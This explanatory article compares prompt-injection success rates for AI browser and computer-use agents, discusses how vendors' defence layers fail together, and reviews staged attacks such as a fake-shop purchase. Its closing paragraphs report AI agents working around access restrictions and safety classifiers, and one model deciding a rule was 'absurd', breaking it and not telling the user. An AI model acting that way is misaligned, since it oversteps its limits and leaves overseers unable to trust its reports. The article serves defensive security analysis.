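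OpenAI's more recent figures give less information about browsing. VentureBeat compared vendors' safety documents and found one injection test for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The test covered connectors, which link a model to outside services such as file storage, and used known attacks. OpenAI gave a single score, with no breakdown by number of attempts. The workplace tests in GPT-6 Astra's system card don't specifically measure attacks from web pages either.

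VentureBeat found no published injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models, and Google's posts on Chrome's defences give no success rates. VentureBeat lists AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, for Meta's open-weight models.

PYMNTS describes Microsoft's defences, which include strengthened system prompts, a technique called spotlighting that isolates untrusted text, and a detection product called Prompt Shields. Customers can't tell from this list how often the defences fail. Perplexity's researchers have published detailed figures on their injection detector, including its false alarms, but the share of attacks the detector misses is different from the rate at which attackers hijack Comet.

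### Why the vendors' numbers cannot be ranked

The figures for ChatGPT agent (33 percent) and Opus 5 (3.7 percent) come from different tests, so their ratio doesn't measure how much more vulnerable ChatGPT agent is. OpenAI's figure covers only attempts to steal data that the agent must first fetch, while Anthropic's covers a different collection of attacks. OpenAI also tested an older model, and it doesn't report the number of cases or the number of attempts per case.

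A fairer comparison uses the same attacks on every model. Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark does this, and Anthropic published these results in the Opus 5 system card:

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
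| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

This is good evidence that the Claude models resisted these particular attacks better than the GPT models did. The benchmark tests models without each vendor's classifiers, permission rules and hard-coded gates, so it doesn't rank browser agents. Even a shared set of attacks can favour some models over others. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable because the contest that produced the attacks included that model.

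How models rank by resistance to attacks can also change from one test to another. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are about equally resistant on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded more than thirty times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5.

### Repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt gives less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

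P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 39 percent of the time. Published results for larger numbers of attempts show how well this calculation predicts actual success rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards.

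| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 34% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 79% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances in every row, probably because some targets are much easier than others. More attempts add little on an easy target where the first has already succeeded, or on a target so hard that all of them fail. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, with an independent 3.7 percent chance of success on every attempt, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 40 of the 129 environments. The attacker actually succeeded in only 11, but more than 40 percent of the attempts in those environments worked.

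An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed much more often than one whose attempts are independent. The automated attacker that Perplexity's researchers used against an unprotected agent succeeded 4 percent of the time on its first attempt and 79 percent of the time within eight attempts. Independent attempts with a 4 percent success rate would succeed within eight tries about 28 percent of the time.

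Attackers can also reach many users with one page. If 10,000 agents read a page that has a 0.5 percent chance of hijacking each one, the expected number of hijackings is 50, whether or not the failures are independent.

Safeguards help against repeated attempts, but sometimes not enough. After 200 attempts, the success rate against Opus 4.6 was 79 percent without Anthropic's safeguards and 57 percent with them. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a single success rate for Opus 4.6 would be misleading.

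### Layers that fail together

Suppose a product has three layers of defence, and each misses 10 percent of attacks. If the layers fail independently, only 0.1 percent of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If all three layers miss the same attacks, 10 percent get through, the same as with one layer.

Most products probably fall between these extremes. Let *q* be the share of attacks that defeat all three layers, and let *m* be the share of the remaining attacks that each layer misses independently. The share that gets through is then

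P(all three miss) = *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*³

If *q* is 5 percent, meaning one attack in twenty defeats every layer, and each layer still misses 10 percent overall, then *m* is about 5.3 percent and about 5 percent of attacks get through. That is fifty times the rate for independent layers. An attacker who discovers which deceptions defeat every layer will use them more often, which increases *q*.

Anthropic designed auto mode so that its probes and its classifier "fail independently". This design makes sense against an injected command, because hiding the command from the probes doesn't make the resulting action look harmless to the classifier. It helps less against a fake shop, which can get past both. Anthropic published only the combined result for the two layers, so outsiders can't check how independently they fail.

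A layer's miss rate also varies with the setting. For Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, Anthropic's probes reduced the attack success rate by about 70 percent in coding (from 7.0 to 2.1 percent) but by only about 28 percent in computer use (from 7.1 to 5.1 percent). A vendor that used the coding figure to estimate a browser agent's safety could be badly wrong.

### Attacks in the wild

Attack success rates measure how often attacks succeed once an agent encounters them, but not how often ordinary users' agents encounter attacks or how much harm the attacks do to those users.

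Real web pages contain prompt injections. The 58,036 pages that Perplexity's researchers collected are the most direct evidence in this field that agents encounter attacks outside the laboratory. But this is a count of pages, so it doesn't show how many agents obeyed the injections or whether anyone lost money.

Researchers staged the best-known failures. Brave's takeover of a Perplexity account, Guardio's purchase at a fake Walmart, LayerX's theft of test credentials, Zenity Labs' Amazon order and Atlas's data leaks on SOPBench all show what an attacker could have done, but none documents a criminal doing it to a customer.

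The lack of documented victims is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A hijacked agent acts from the user's own logged-in account, so its orders may look ordinary to a shop or bank. A user who notices an unwanted message or purchase may assume the agent made a mistake, and vendors don't have to publish every complaint.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In other cases, Claude worked around restrictions on data protected by an access token or a fee. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House, and reported that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. These incidents happened during Anthropic's own testing and internal use, so they don't show how often attackers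 succeed against customers.

Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 and its earlier versions also found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (individual model outputs). A long task can involve many completions, so this figure can't be compared with an attack success rate per attempt. In one case, Opus 5 had clear instructions not to use a particular method to open web pages. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the rule, decided that a strict reading would be "absurd", and justified using the method anyway. It did not tell the user that it had broken the rule.
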